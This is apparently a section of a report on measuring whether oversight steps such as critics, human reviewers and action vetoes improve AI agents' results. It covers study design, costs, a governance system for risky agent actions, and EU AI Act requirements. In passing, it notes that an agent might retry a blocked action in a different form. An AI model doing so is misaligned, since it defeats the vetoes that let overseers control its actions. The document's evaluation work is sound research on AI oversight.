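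In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, and half of them also received research advice from GPT-4. Those with the advice were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%. Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, often because they found nothing to contradict those answers. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any oversight method with simply accepting the model's answers, much as Ning and colleagues compared revision with the second model working alone.

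In the same experiment, the advice significantly lowered people's final confidence in the right answer in the first wave of participants (p = 0.029), but not in the second (p = 0.83). Based on the published averages and standard deviations, and assuming equal-sized groups, the two effects differ by only about 1.4 standard errors, so there is little reason to think the advice worked differently in the two waves.

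### What to report and when to retest

A reader can judge whether a result might carry over only if the experimenter publishes enough detail. This is a reasonable minimum:

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact version and reasoning effort of the overseen model and the overseer | A new version or setting may respond differently |
| Harness, prompts and what happens after a veto or revision | These can change which design works best |
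| Number of tasks, and of runs per task | Needed to estimate the effect of chance |
| Recoveries and disruptions for each model | Needed to predict the net effect at another failure rate |
| Net effect for each model, with a confidence interval | An average can hide a model that the step harms |
| Result of comparing a model with itself | Indicates how large a difference chance alone produces |

The comparison in the last row takes little effort but is often missing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes one as a standard check, and placebo replay makes a similar comparison for a single intervention.

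Since even successive versions from one developer can behave very differently, a developer should repeat the test whenever the overseen model or the overseer changes. The repeat should mainly establish whether the step still helps, by testing its net effect with the new model against zero. Claiming that the effect hasn't changed takes more evidence, because a small experiment can easily miss a large change. To support that claim, the developer should decide in advance how much change is tolerable and check that the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that limit.

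The number of runs needed depends mostly on the smallest effect that matters. The HotPotQA experiment ran 100 tasks three times each, with and without the critic. Those 600 runs per model can detect effects of about 5 points, and detecting effects half that size would take about 2,400. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend nine runs per agent to detect a two-point gain. With 500 programming tasks and two conditions, that comes to 9,000 runs.

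Xiang and colleagues reported costs of $0.23 to $0.44 per task for programming problems. At that rate, 600 runs would cost about $140 to $260, and 9,000 runs about $2,100 to $4,000. Longer tasks and human scoring would raise the cost. These sums are small for a company that relies on the step, though perhaps not for a small team whose supplier updates its model every few weeks. A 50-task pilot is much cheaper and would catch a collapse like MiniMax's. But it has to use the tasks the system will face, because Vasudev and colleagues consider it unreliable to apply a pilot's rates to a different type of task.

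### "Model-agnostic" mechanisms

Some oversight designs are said to work with any model. This can mean that a developer can install the mechanism around any model, or that it has a similar effect on all of them. Evidence that a mechanism can be installed around any model is not evidence that its effect will be similar across models.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Zexun Wang, 2026) describes a "model-agnostic" system for governing agents. Before an agent takes a risky action, such as publishing data outside the company, the system converts the request into a standard record that includes who authorised the action, where the data would go and whether anyone can still stop it. The system then allows the action, requires a simulation first, sends it to a person for approval, or blocks it. Afterwards, it stores the outcome as evidence for an audit.

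Wang tested the system on 24 scenarios, each in four types of software environment, for 96 cases in total. The system chose the intended response in every case, while a set of fixed rules did so in 58%. Because the four versions of each scenario are closely related, the test is closer to 24 independent cases than to 96. Even with no errors in 24 independent cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 12%.

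These results support the claim that the mechanism can work in different environments, except those where the system receives a record only after the action has taken place. In those environments, it can't veto anything and amounts to passive logging. Zexun Wang acknowledges this limit and has the record specify whether an approval could have stopped the action.

The test varied the environment but not the language model, and it measured whether the system chose the intended response, not whether agents then completed their tasks. One model might find a safe alternative after a block, while another might give up or try the same action in a different form. The system would have worked correctly with both models, but the recoveries and disruptions could be very different.

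Some guarantees hold for any model because they depend only on the software around it. If the harness controls the only route to the payment system, a vetoed refund won't go through, whichever model proposed it. The protection that Ali's evidence gate gives to correct proposals also holds for any model. Whether customers get the right refund more often also depends on the model, so it has to be measured.

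### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals mainly with the mechanism of oversight. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and can override or stop them. It also calls for overseers to be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, the problem that Recchia and colleagues observed. But it doesn't explicitly require evidence that human intervention improves a particular system's results, or a new measurement when the underlying model changes.

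The word "effectively" may give regulators a reason to ask for such evidence. Article 9, on risk management, also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics chosen in advance. Those metrics could include recoveries and disruptions, but the article doesn't specify them.

These requirements don't apply yet. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For many of them, coverage may depend largely on whether replacing the language model counts as such a change.
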